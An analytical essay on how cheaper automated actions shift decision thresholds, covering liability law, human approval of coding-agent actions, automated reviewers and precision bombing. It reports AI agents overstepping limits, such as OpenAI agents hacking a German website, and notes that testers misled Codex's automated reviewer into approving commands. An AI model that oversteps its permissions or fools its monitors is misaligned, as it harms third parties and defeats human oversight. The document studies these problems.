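High costs also prevent good actions. At a cost of 4, the careless deployer in the example misses 53 of the 100 candidates that warrant action. Police who can't afford to follow anyone will spare innocent drivers but also miss traffickers. In one of the beeper cases, the Supreme Court complained that objections to cheaper tracking treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that greater efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

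Cost also does little to restrain a deployer with plenty of money or a strong interest in its targets. If a right action is worth 100 instead of 10, a cost of 4 gives a threshold of 0.04 instead of 0.40. Bankston and Soltani cite a report that, after *Jones*, the FBI in many cases replaced GPS trackers with teams of six to eight agents, which a small police department could hardly have done. Cost therefore gives less protection to an innocent person who greatly interests a rich agency than to a guilty person whom nobody much wants to catch.

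A warrant avoids some of these problems because it restricts p directly. The police must show a judge that they have probable cause, no matter how much they want the suspect or how little the tracking costs. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes another option, which is to cap the number of searches and seizures in a given period.

Automatic number-plate readers show how far the cost has fallen since *Jones*. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, Flock Safety's cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month, and its software alerts police within seconds. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), an opinion piece, describes police in Arkansas holding a couple and their baby at gunpoint because a plate reader had wrongly flagged their car as stolen. The harm of an error can therefore fall on someone other than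 the organisation that made or bought the system. The Flaw describes another case, in which a man named Upchurch received a $35,000 settlement from the officer who arrested him, although the judge reportedly blamed Flock. Neither article gives the number of false alerts or compares it with earlier years, so they don't establish whether police now act on weaker evidence.

### Liability and its weak points

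Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. If a deployer had to compensate every victim in full, s would be 1 and the private threshold would equal the social one. A legislator wouldn't have to know the right threshold, because the deployer would have a reason to find it. Unlike a high cost of action, liability also leaves the deployer free to act cheaply when the evidence is strong.

But a deployer pays only if the victim notices the error, can prove it and is willing to sue. Suppose that half of the victims notice, half of those can prove their case, and a fifth of those sue and recover the full harm. Then s, the share of the harm the deployer expects to pay, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. At a cost of 0.1, the deployer sets its threshold at 0.034 and takes about 353 wrong actions, compared with 36 under full liability. Courts could make up for this by awarding twenty times the harm to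 the few who win, but they would need to know how many victims never come to court, and the deployer would need enough money to pay.

A wrong action is hardest to notice when it is secret, as when a GPS tracker is put on the wrong car. A customer whose payment fails will notice, but may blame the bank or a typing mistake. Carelessness is also hard to prove because the deployer has the scores and the threshold. A customer can show that the payment was honest, but this doesn't prove that the shop was careless, since even a good threshold leads to some wrong actions. And a €40 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Deployers that make many small errors may therefore face less pressure from the courts than those that make a few terrible ones, even if the total harm is the same.

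The value of s also varies between victims. If an action costs 0.1, a deployer that optimises would set a threshold of 0.34 for people who are certain to sue over a mistake and 0.01 for people who never would. Even without intending to discriminate, a deployer that adjusts its thresholds to reduce complaints and legal bills will gradually become more careful with people who complain and have lawyers.

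Lawmakers can address each of these weak points. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill for US states that would let victims recover damages without proving negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary, victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, which helps those who find out late. They could sue as a group, and companies couldn't force them into private arbitration or rely on liability waivers. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so it wouldn't help the customer with the €40 loss.

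Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate (text on congress.wiki), a person claiming that an AI product had a defective design would normally have to prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. That is difficult for someone who has never seen how the system works.

It also matters which company pays. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to pass liability on to deployers, which have little ability to test the models. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible for flaws in a model, such as overconfident probabilities. But a shop that decides to block every payment with a 1% chance of being fraudulent has chosen that threshold itself. Making the developer pay for the resulting errors would raise the shop's s only if the developer passed the cost back to the shop, for instance by charging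 more to customers that cause many claims. Developers should pay for a bad threshold when they set it themselves, for example by selling an agent with settings that the buyer can't change.

### The law on AI agents in late 2026

Most new proposals in the United States focus on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft is one of three major bills on advanced AI before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. It has one Republican backer, and even if it passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman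 Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The law might have little effect on loose thresholds, depending on how courts interpret the word "unintended." An agent that breaks into another company's computers when its task was to fix a bug has clearly done something its developer didn't intend. But a fraud filter that refuses an honest customer at a 1% threshold is working exactly as the shop configured it, so a court might decide that the law covers the agent and not the filter.

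In October, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a ban on separate state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Not every proposal would raise s. The RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they trained their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had also turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill.

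None of these federal proposals has been enacted, so people harmed by an AI agent in the United States still depend mainly on general negligence and product liability law, plus any rules their state has added.

A new European Union law on defective products doesn't cover lost money, the most common kind of loss from routine automated errors. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt Directive 2024/2853, which treats software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, will be liable for damage from defects even if it wasn't at fault, and can't avoid liability by having the victim sign a waiver. The directive covers physical injury, psychological harm and the destruction of personal data, but a customer who loses savings because an agent made a bad transfer can't recover them under it. JPMorgan Chase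 warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a complete set of rules in its AI Act.

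Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the EU's AI Office to demand information from makers of general-purpose models and to fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). But a fine for poor safety practices doesn't have the same effect as liability for each error. If the fine's size doesn't depend on the number of wrong actions, it gives the deployer no reason to avoid one more.

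### Reputation and lost customers

A deployer can bear part of the harm without any lawsuit. A shop that refuses an honest customer loses the sale and may lose the customer. Elkan's card company counted a customer's annoyance as a cost to itself. This pressure works best when the victim is a repeat customer who knows about the error and can go elsewhere. It works badly for someone who depends on a government benefit, since the agency that wrongly stops it has no competitors. It also works badly for someone whose car a camera misidentifies, since that person isn't the camera company's customer.

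Even when the person harmed is a customer, the deployer's loss may have little to do with the harm. A shop with a 30% profit margin loses €12 when it refuses a €40 purchase, whether the customer wanted a toy or urgently needed a pair of glasses. If every shop uses the same fraud software, the customer may be refused at the next one too, and no shop gains much by being more careful than its rivals.

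Bad publicity can cost a company far more than losing any one customer, but it is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. A newspaper may run the same story about a company that made 100 wrong decisions and one that made 600. Once the story is out, the next wrong action does little further damage to the company's reputation, and the threshold depends on the cost of that next action. Companies can also keep errors quiet. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report from September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and hadn't disclosed it. The incident could not have driven customers away during those weeks.

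## Whether checking before acting still pays

So far the deployer has had two options: to act or to leave a candidate alone. Often it can also check first, for example by phoning a customer before refusing a payment. Suppose a check costs k and always reveals the truth. The deployer then acts only on candidates that warrant it, so checking is worth p(B − c) − k on average. Acting without a check is worth pB − (1 − p)sH − c. Checking is the better of the two when

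k < (1 − p)(c + sH).

The right-hand side is the probability that the action would be wrong times the deployer's loss from a wrong action, which is the most a check can save. So the deployer should act without checking when p is above 1 − k/(c + sH). It should ignore candidates with p below k/(B − c), because too few of them warrant action to justify the checks. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that doctors call these limits the test-treatment threshold and the test threshold, respectively.

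In the worked example, a right action is worth 10 and the deployer bears none of the harm of wrong ones. If a check costs 0.3 and an action costs 1, the deployer checks everyone for whom the probability that acting is right is between about 0.03 and 0.70. If an action costs 0.1, the deployer checks nobody, because a check costs three times as much as the wrong action it might prevent. The deployer then acts on everyone whose probability is above 0.01.

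| Cost of an action (c) | Cost of a check (k) | Range of p checked | Checks | Right actions | Wrong actions | Deployer's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.70 | 426 | 94 | 4 | 714 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | none | 0 | 99 | 596 | 918 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.70 | 848 | 100 | 4 | 962 |

Without checks, the same fall in the cost of an action raised wrong actions from 164 to 596. With checks available, it raises them from 4 to 596, because the deployer both lowers its threshold and stops checking. If checks also become ten times cheaper, wrong actions go back to 4. The outcome therefore depends on how much cheaper checks become, though their cost doesn't have to fall as far as the cost of actions. In this example, the deployer starts checking some candidates again once a check costs less than 0.099, about a third of its original cost.

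Liability also makes checking worthwhile again. Suppose again that each wrong action does 5 units of harm. With c at 0.1 and k at 0.3, a deployer that bears a fifth of the harm checks everyone between 0.03 and 0.73, while one that bears a twentieth checks only those between 0.03 and 0.14. For a deployer that bears all the harm, cheaper actions lower the point above which it acts without checking only from 0.95 to 0.94.

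Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking won't keep up with automation. In their model, computing power keeps pushing down the cost of automating work, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Deploying unverified agents then becomes rational for the deployer, and other people bear much of the risk. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how fast the gap is growing. It also assumes that good checks need people. Some clearly do. For example, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies the same trade-off to content moderation, calculates the cost of a review as the moderator's time multiplied by an hourly wage.

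### Cheap drugs and cheap tests in Kenya

A check that makes mistakes can be useless even if it takes no time or money. Suppose a candidate has p = 0.15 and the check gives the right answer 90% of the time. A negative result lowers p to about 0.02. A deployer with a threshold of 0.10 would then leave the candidate alone, but one with a threshold of 0.01 would act whatever the result, so it has no reason to check. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives doctors the same advice about a tuberculosis test, which is useful only if the result could move the patient across the treatment threshold.

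Cohen, Dupas and Schaner (2015), in *Price Subsidies, Diagnostic Tests, and Targeting of Malaria Treatment*, tested the effects of cheap actions and cheap checks on more than 2,700 households in western Kenya. The action was taking artemisinin combination therapy (ACT), the most effective malaria drug there, which local shops sold at randomly varied discounts. A 92% discount raised the share of illnesses that people treated with ACT from 19% to 41%, but only 56% of the treatments sold at that discount went to people who had malaria, compared with 75% at an 80% discount.

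This is good evidence that a lower price can reduce the share of actions that are right. Children received the drug just as often at the smaller discount, so the extra treatments at the 92% discount went mainly to adults, who were much less likely to have malaria. But part of the effect came from people switching drugs. At the 92% discount, an adult dose of ACT cost no more than the cheapest older drug, so some of these adults might otherwise have taken a different malaria drug on equally weak evidence.

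Cheap tests doubled the rate at which people tested for malaria, but more than half of those who tested negative took the discounted drug anyway. The tests missed about 8% of infections in the field and gave about 3% false positives. Only 21% of the teenagers and adults who took the drug had malaria, and a negative result would have reduced a 21% chance of having it to about 2%. People who took the drug after testing negative may have thought a cheap pill was still worth taking, or they may not have trusted the test. Cohen and colleagues note that their study was too short to show whether people would learn to trust it.

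*Improving rational use of ACTs through diagnosis-dependent subsidies* describes a later Kenyan trial that offered free tests and gave the discount only to people who tested positive. This keeps treatment cheap after a positive test and makes treatment without a test expensive again. The approach works less well if the action becomes cheap without a subsidy, and *A cluster-randomized trial of client and provider-directed financial interventions* reports that ACT prices have since fallen in this way.

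### Whether AI models know when to ask

An AI agent that can hand a case to a person faces the same choice. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a calibrated agent should hand over a case when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time)/(cost of an error). This threshold is also the upper limit in the checking rule. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

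DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models each from the GPT-5, Qwen3.5, Llama and Mistral families. The models had to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, which comments people would find toxic, and which films they would prefer. Most also responded to a set of moral dilemmas. The researchers gave each model the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for the case at hand, to separate the model's threshold from its confidence in its own predictions.

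A model's threshold, the accuracy at which it acted half the time, was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for the smaller Qwen model, 81% for the larger Qwen model, and at least 85% for the other five. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%, so two of the models act too readily and six ask too often. But the cost of an error wasn't stated in these runs, and GPT-5-nano's 91% would be about right for a deployer whose errors cost ten times as much as a review. The variation between models may matter more than the average, because a deployer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points, perhaps without noticing.

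Stating the cost ratio and allowing more reasoning raised the share of cases in which GPT-5-mini made the better choice from 65% to 87%. Further training on examples that calculated the expected cost of an error worked best. The smaller Qwen model then chose correctly in at least 98% of cases, even for film preferences, which weren't in its training. But those cases all stated the probability of being right. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that probability, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases at a cost ratio of four. The training had taught it the arithmetic, but the deployer would still have to supply a calibrated probability.

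The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 in the formula with q, the probability that the reviewer is right, and adds a term for the cost of the agent's remaining work. When an error costs four times as much as a review and no work remains, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 55%.

### How people approve agents' actions

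Most of the data on human reviewers comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These high rates don't necessarily mean that users are careless, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes.

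A better test is whether people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so ordinary users may refuse more often. Low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions, although testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. People can also decide hastily when much more is at stake, and have reportedly approved bombing targets and rejected insurance claims in seconds.

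The checking rule suggests that skipping some checks is sensible. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds and a developer's time costs $120 an hour, a check costs 50 cents. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, reading them all pays only if a bad action costs the developer more than about $17 on average. Overwriting a scratch file costs much less than that and deleting a company's database far more, but the request may not make clear which is about to happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but could do anything. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. (These are reports of damage only, so they don't give the risk per action.)

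People also move towards automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work. Even if that is right, the interruptions may not catch many dangerous actions, because the most common reasons for them were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow or stuck (17%).

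Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the main problem. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't explain these results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

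Studies disagree about whether people are getting less careful with the code itself. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The agents' code may have improved, though, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

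By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings could be right if more changes are reviewed but each review is less thorough. Neither study measured the effect of price, so they are only indirect evidence of how cheaper actions affect checking.

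### Machine checking at scale

Automated reviewers are the best reason to expect that cheap automation could make deployers more careful. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team users for these checks and made them the default for new sessions. Before that, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, so the change adds a check for those users.

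The reviewer uses a quick filter to decide whether to block each action, then a slower step to reconsider only what the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that the reviewer is much better than no checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

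OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what it can change. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

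Both companies tested their own products, and evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the automated reviewer. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Machine checking has to catch mistakes that the agent would miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. This is a concern for both systems, because Claude models review Claude Code and GPT models review Codex. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that they can't influence its decision, but this doesn't help with mistakes that both models would miss.

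Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

The checks also have to be good enough for people to act on them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 code changes and found that projects accepted 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. In most of the 98 rejected AI-reviewed changes it looked at more closely, no more than 30% of the AI's comments were useful. The gap in acceptance may exist because people chose to review the more promising changes. But a reviewer that produces many useless comments takes up people's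 time in addition to its computing bill. OpenAI found that a code reviewer needs access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, which makes a good check slower and more expensive than a quick look at the change.

### Cheaper evidence, waiting and smaller actions

A deployer can also use cheap computing to gather more evidence before it decides. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) models a person who chooses when to stop gathering information, with a constant cost for each unit of time spent. In models of this kind, cheaper information makes it worth searching longer. Quick decisions are also more likely to be correct than slow ones, as long as the person's initial beliefs were right. The shop's automated check of a customer's history, which now costs a fraction of a cent, could provide the sort of evidence that makes a deployer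 more careful.

Easily gathered evidence is less useful to a deployer that is already confident. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) shows that people who start with a strong belief can do best by giving up some accuracy for speed, even when learning is easy enough to be worthwhile. If the strong belief comes from an overconfident model, the deployer will stop gathering evidence too early. More evidence therefore makes a deployer more careful only if its initial probabilities are roughly right, the evidence could change its decision, and the effort of gathering it is small compared with the harm of a wrong action.

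A deployer can also check by waiting. A shop with doubts about a payment can accept it and hold the parcel for a day in case the cardholder reports a theft. Suppose that waiting always reveals the truth and loses only a fraction f of the value of a right action. The checking rule then applies with k = pfB, since the deployer loses value only on candidates that warrant action. In the worked example with c at 0.1, if a delay loses 1% of that value, the deployer waits on every candidate with p below 0.50 and takes 15 wrong actions instead of 596. If a delay loses 10%, it waits only on those below 0.09.

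Automation helps here because a machine can watch many candidates for a long time at little cost. But waiting works only if the truth is likely to emerge while the candidate is still there. A shop that sells instant downloads, for example, has no parcel to hold. Watching people can also harm them, as with GPS trackers, and a deployer that ignores this harm may wait too often.

Finally, the deployer can take a smaller action or one that it can undo. Such an action has a smaller H, which lowers its best threshold, and having it available can raise the threshold for the drastic action. Suppose that closing an account is worth 10 if the customer is a fraudster and does 5 units of harm if not, while freezing it for a day is worth 8 and does 1 unit of harm. Each costs 0.1, and the shop bears all the harm. If the shop can only close accounts, it should close one when the probability of fraud is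 above 0.34. If it can also freeze them, it should freeze above 0.12 and close only above 0.67. The shop then acts wrongly against more customers but closes fewer accounts. A shop that bears none of the harm would never freeze an account, because closing it costs the same and is worth more.

Coding agents already rely on reversibility. Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, because developers can undo them with version control. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. When Wu and colleagues surveyed people about what would justify giving agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were limits on the agents, visible behaviour or reversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

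A reversible action still does harm until someone reverses it. A person has to notice each error and spend time fixing it, so undoing thousands of mistakes can cost far more than making them. If nobody has the time, a freeze that should last a day can last for weeks.

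## What precision-guided bombs did to the choice of targets

The effort needed to destroy a target from the air fell sharply decades before AI agents existed. In 1944, knocking out an important German target took an average of 1,000 B-17 bomber flights, according to *Understanding the Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Precision Strike*, by the American defence think tank CSBA. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a B-2 bomber could reliably do it with one bomb and then attack up to fifteen more targets on the same flight. If the economic argument is right, air forces should have started to bomb targets they would once have left alone.

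The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam carried a road and a railway on a concrete pillar 16 feet thick. According to *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Correll, 2010), by 1972 American forces had flown 871 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft without bringing it down. On 13 May 1972, F-4 fighters hit it with 26 laser-guided bombs and knocked its western span off its support.

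### How guided bombs reach their aim point

An unguided bomb falls wherever the aircraft's motion and the wind carry it. If the crew releases it half a second late, it can miss by hundreds of feet. A *precision-guided munition* is a bomb or missile that steers itself, or that someone steers, to its aim point.

With the first laser-guided bombs, one aircraft circled the target and shone a laser at it while a second dropped the bomb into the cone of reflected light. A sensor in the bomb's nose detected the light, and fins steered the bomb towards its source. In combat tests in 1968, the 2,000-pound version landed an average of 20 feet from the target. Cloud and smoke can block the laser. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that the United States first used in the Kosovo war of 1999, avoids this problem by using GPS to steer an ordinary bomb to coordinates loaded by the crew. It is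 somewhat less accurate than a laser-guided bomb but works in any weather.

Both methods make a bomb more likely to hit its aim point, but they don't help the attacker identify what is there. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, describe how American aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan by mistake. The weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. Guided bombs therefore make a target easier to destroy, and usually reduce collateral damage, without changing p, the probability that the target warrants attack. Better surveillance can improve p, but it is a separate technology.

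### Cost per bomb and cost per target

Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* gives the number of unguided 2,000-pound bombs needed for a 90% chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target from medium altitude. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank, gives figures for a target of the same area in the 1991 Gulf War.

| War and type of bomb | Bombs | Flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
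| Second World War, unguided | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea, unguided | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam, unguided | 176 | 44 |
| Gulf War, unguided | 30 | 8 |
| Gulf War, laser-guided | 1 | 1 |

The first row is probably too high. It is based on half of all bombs landing more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, whereas Correll puts the figure for 1943 at 1,200 feet. Hallion's Korean row gives 1,100 bombs at 1,000 feet, so the World War II number at 1,200 feet should be below 2,000. Even from that lower start, the number of bombs needed fell hugely. US Air Force figures reproduced in Mehuron's *Evolution of Precision Strike* show a similar pattern in the tonnage needed to destroy a bridge: 240 tons from B-17s, 200 tons of unguided bombs from F-4s, 12.5 tons of laser-guided bombs from F-4s, and 4 tons from F-117s in 1991.

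A guided bomb costs about fifteen times as much as an unguided one. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists 210,004 unguided bombs that cost $432 million and 9,342 guided bombs that cost $298 million, or about $2,060 and $31,900 each. At those prices, the 30 unguided bombs in the table cost about $62,000. Using a guided bomb instead halves the cost of bombs per target and cuts the number of flights from eight to one.

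In practice, one bomb per target was too optimistic. Air Force Magazine puts the Gulf War average at 2.2 guided munitions per target destroyed, which would cost about $70,000 if all of them were bombs. That is slightly more than the cost of the 30 unguided bombs, so the saving would have to come from needing fewer aircraft, using less fuel and putting fewer crews at risk. GAO found much heavier use, averaging 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions per target destroyed. The two sources may have counted targets differently, since a "target" can be one building or a whole airfield. GAO also found no consistent relationship between the use of guided munitions and success in destroying targets. The cost of destroying a target had clearly fallen since 1944, but the saving from guidance alone in 1991 is much less certain.

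Guided weapons then spread quickly. They made up less than 1% of the munitions that American aircraft dropped in Vietnam, about 8% in the Gulf War and 68% in Iraq in 2003. Correll puts the share in Kosovo at 35% and credits guided weapons with 74% of the targets destroyed there. By 2013, according to Markham and Schmitt, a JDAM kit cost $22,000, a price that less advanced militaries could afford.

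The Tomahawk cruise missiles of 1991 cost about $2.9 million each, so GAO concluded that relatively few targets in an air campaign would be worth one. With the same chance of success, a target would have to be worth about 90 times as much to justify a Tomahawk as to justify a guided bomb. (This leaves out the cost of the aircraft that carries the bomb and the risk to its crew, which is the main reason to use a missile.)

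### Targets that became acceptable

Some targets became acceptable because bombs got more accurate. In 1972, the US Air Force bombed the port at Haiphong without endangering foreign ships in the harbour, and destroyed North Vietnam's largest power plant without damaging the dam beside it. Correll attributes both attacks to precision-guided bombs. Hallion writes that before the Gulf War, coalition leaders became "very comfortable" with attacks deep inside major cities once they were assured that the accuracy claims were realistic. He thinks leaders would not have considered such attacks possible two decades earlier.

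In these cases, leaders could keep the same tolerance for harm to bystanders and still approve more targets, because each attack endangered fewer of them. There is no sign that leaders accepted weaker evidence about what they were bombing. Some targets would have come back onto the list even without precision-guided bombs, for political reasons, because the United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 and resumed after the North invaded the South in 1972.

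The claim also depends on the starting point. Kenneth Rizer, a US Air Force officer, writes in *Bombing Dual-Use Targets* that American aircraft firebombed or dropped atomic bombs on more than 65 cities in the Second World War and killed 330,000 civilians in Japan alone. The inaccuracy of the bombs hadn't protected those cities. Later leaders ruled out such attacks because they were no longer willing to kill so many civilians, and guided bombs then made it possible to attack cities again while killing far fewer.

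The evidence that air forces attacked less valuable targets is weaker. The best example comes from Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. Bales and Mutschler report in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that over a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, fishing boats and wells. They argue that the two countries would have considered it a waste of resources to bomb most of these places with unguided weapons, and that guided weapons made bombing them cost-efficient. This is what the formula predicts when c falls. But Bales and Mutschler are inferring what commanders would have thought, and cite no case in which a commander rejected a target as too expensive and later approved it.

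Air forces have also bombed on weak evidence when a target was valuable enough. The military scholar Amos Fox recounts that in March and April 2003, the United States tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders from the air. The strikes missed all of them and killed more than 100 bystanders. One strike hit Dora Farms, where intelligence suggested that Saddam Hussein might be hiding, but he wasn't there. But these targets were so valuable that the United States might have attacked them on the same evidence with unguided bombs, so the strikes don't show that guidance lowered its threshold.

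### Power stations and other dual-use targets

A *dual-use* facility serves both soldiers and civilians. Power stations are the most important example. Under the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may aim only at military objectives and must not cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The second requirement is called proportionality.

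Shue and Wippman (2002), in *Limiting Attacks on Dual-Use Facilities Performing Indispensable Civilian Functions*, explain how these rules can fail to protect a power station that civilians depend on. If a country has two power plants side by side, one for the army and one for civilians, an attacker may bomb the army's plant but must count any damage to the civilian one as incidental harm. If a single plant serves both, it is simply a military objective on a permissive reading of the law. The loss of civilian electricity is then not counted, because no separate civilian object is damaged, even though civilians lose just as much.

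In 1991, the coalition destroyed much of Iraq's electricity supply, which water purification and sewage treatment depended on. Epidemics of cholera and typhoid followed. According to Rizer, the whole air campaign killed 3,000 civilians directly, and the loss of power killed perhaps as many as 100,000 indirectly. Shue and Wippman cite an estimate of more than 70,000 indirect deaths. These figures are uncertain, partly because UN sanctions and Saddam Hussein's neglect of repairs prolonged the damage. But on Rizer's figures, planners who counted only direct deaths would have counted about 3% of the total. Guided bombs reduced direct deaths but not indirect ones, which planners left out, so a power station could look like an almost harmless target.

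Rizer sets out the Air Force's legal case for these attacks. The United States hadn't ratified Protocol I, and the older conventions prohibit only wilful or wanton harm to civilians, with an exception for military necessity. A precise attack on a power station is neither wilful nor wanton if the aim is to disable the enemy's communications. Even under Protocol I, lawyers disagreed about whether indirect deaths count. Counting them raises the problem of when to stop, because an attacker can't be responsible for every death in the following decades.

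Rizer is not fully persuaded by this case. He writes that ignoring indirect effects "seems absurd", and suspects that the Air Force valued dual-use targets partly because they let it pressure civilian morale without attacking civilians directly.

Shue and Wippman consider three standards. The most permissive counts only direct harm. A stricter one adds long-term harm and the combined effect of many attacks, since civilians may be able to bear the loss of one power station but not of twenty. For facilities that civilians need to survive, they prefer a third standard, which would also require a compelling military advantage. An attacker that couldn't meet this standard would have to bomb, say, a command centre instead of the power station that supplies it.

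American air doctrine had favoured attacks on an enemy's economy since the 1930s, so guided bombs weren't the original reason for attacking electricity. Their accuracy made the doctrine easier to carry out, and perhaps led some officers to want to extend it further. In 2000, Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force colonel, proposed attacking "entirely new categories of property" that the law then protected, although he excluded anything civilians needed to survive.

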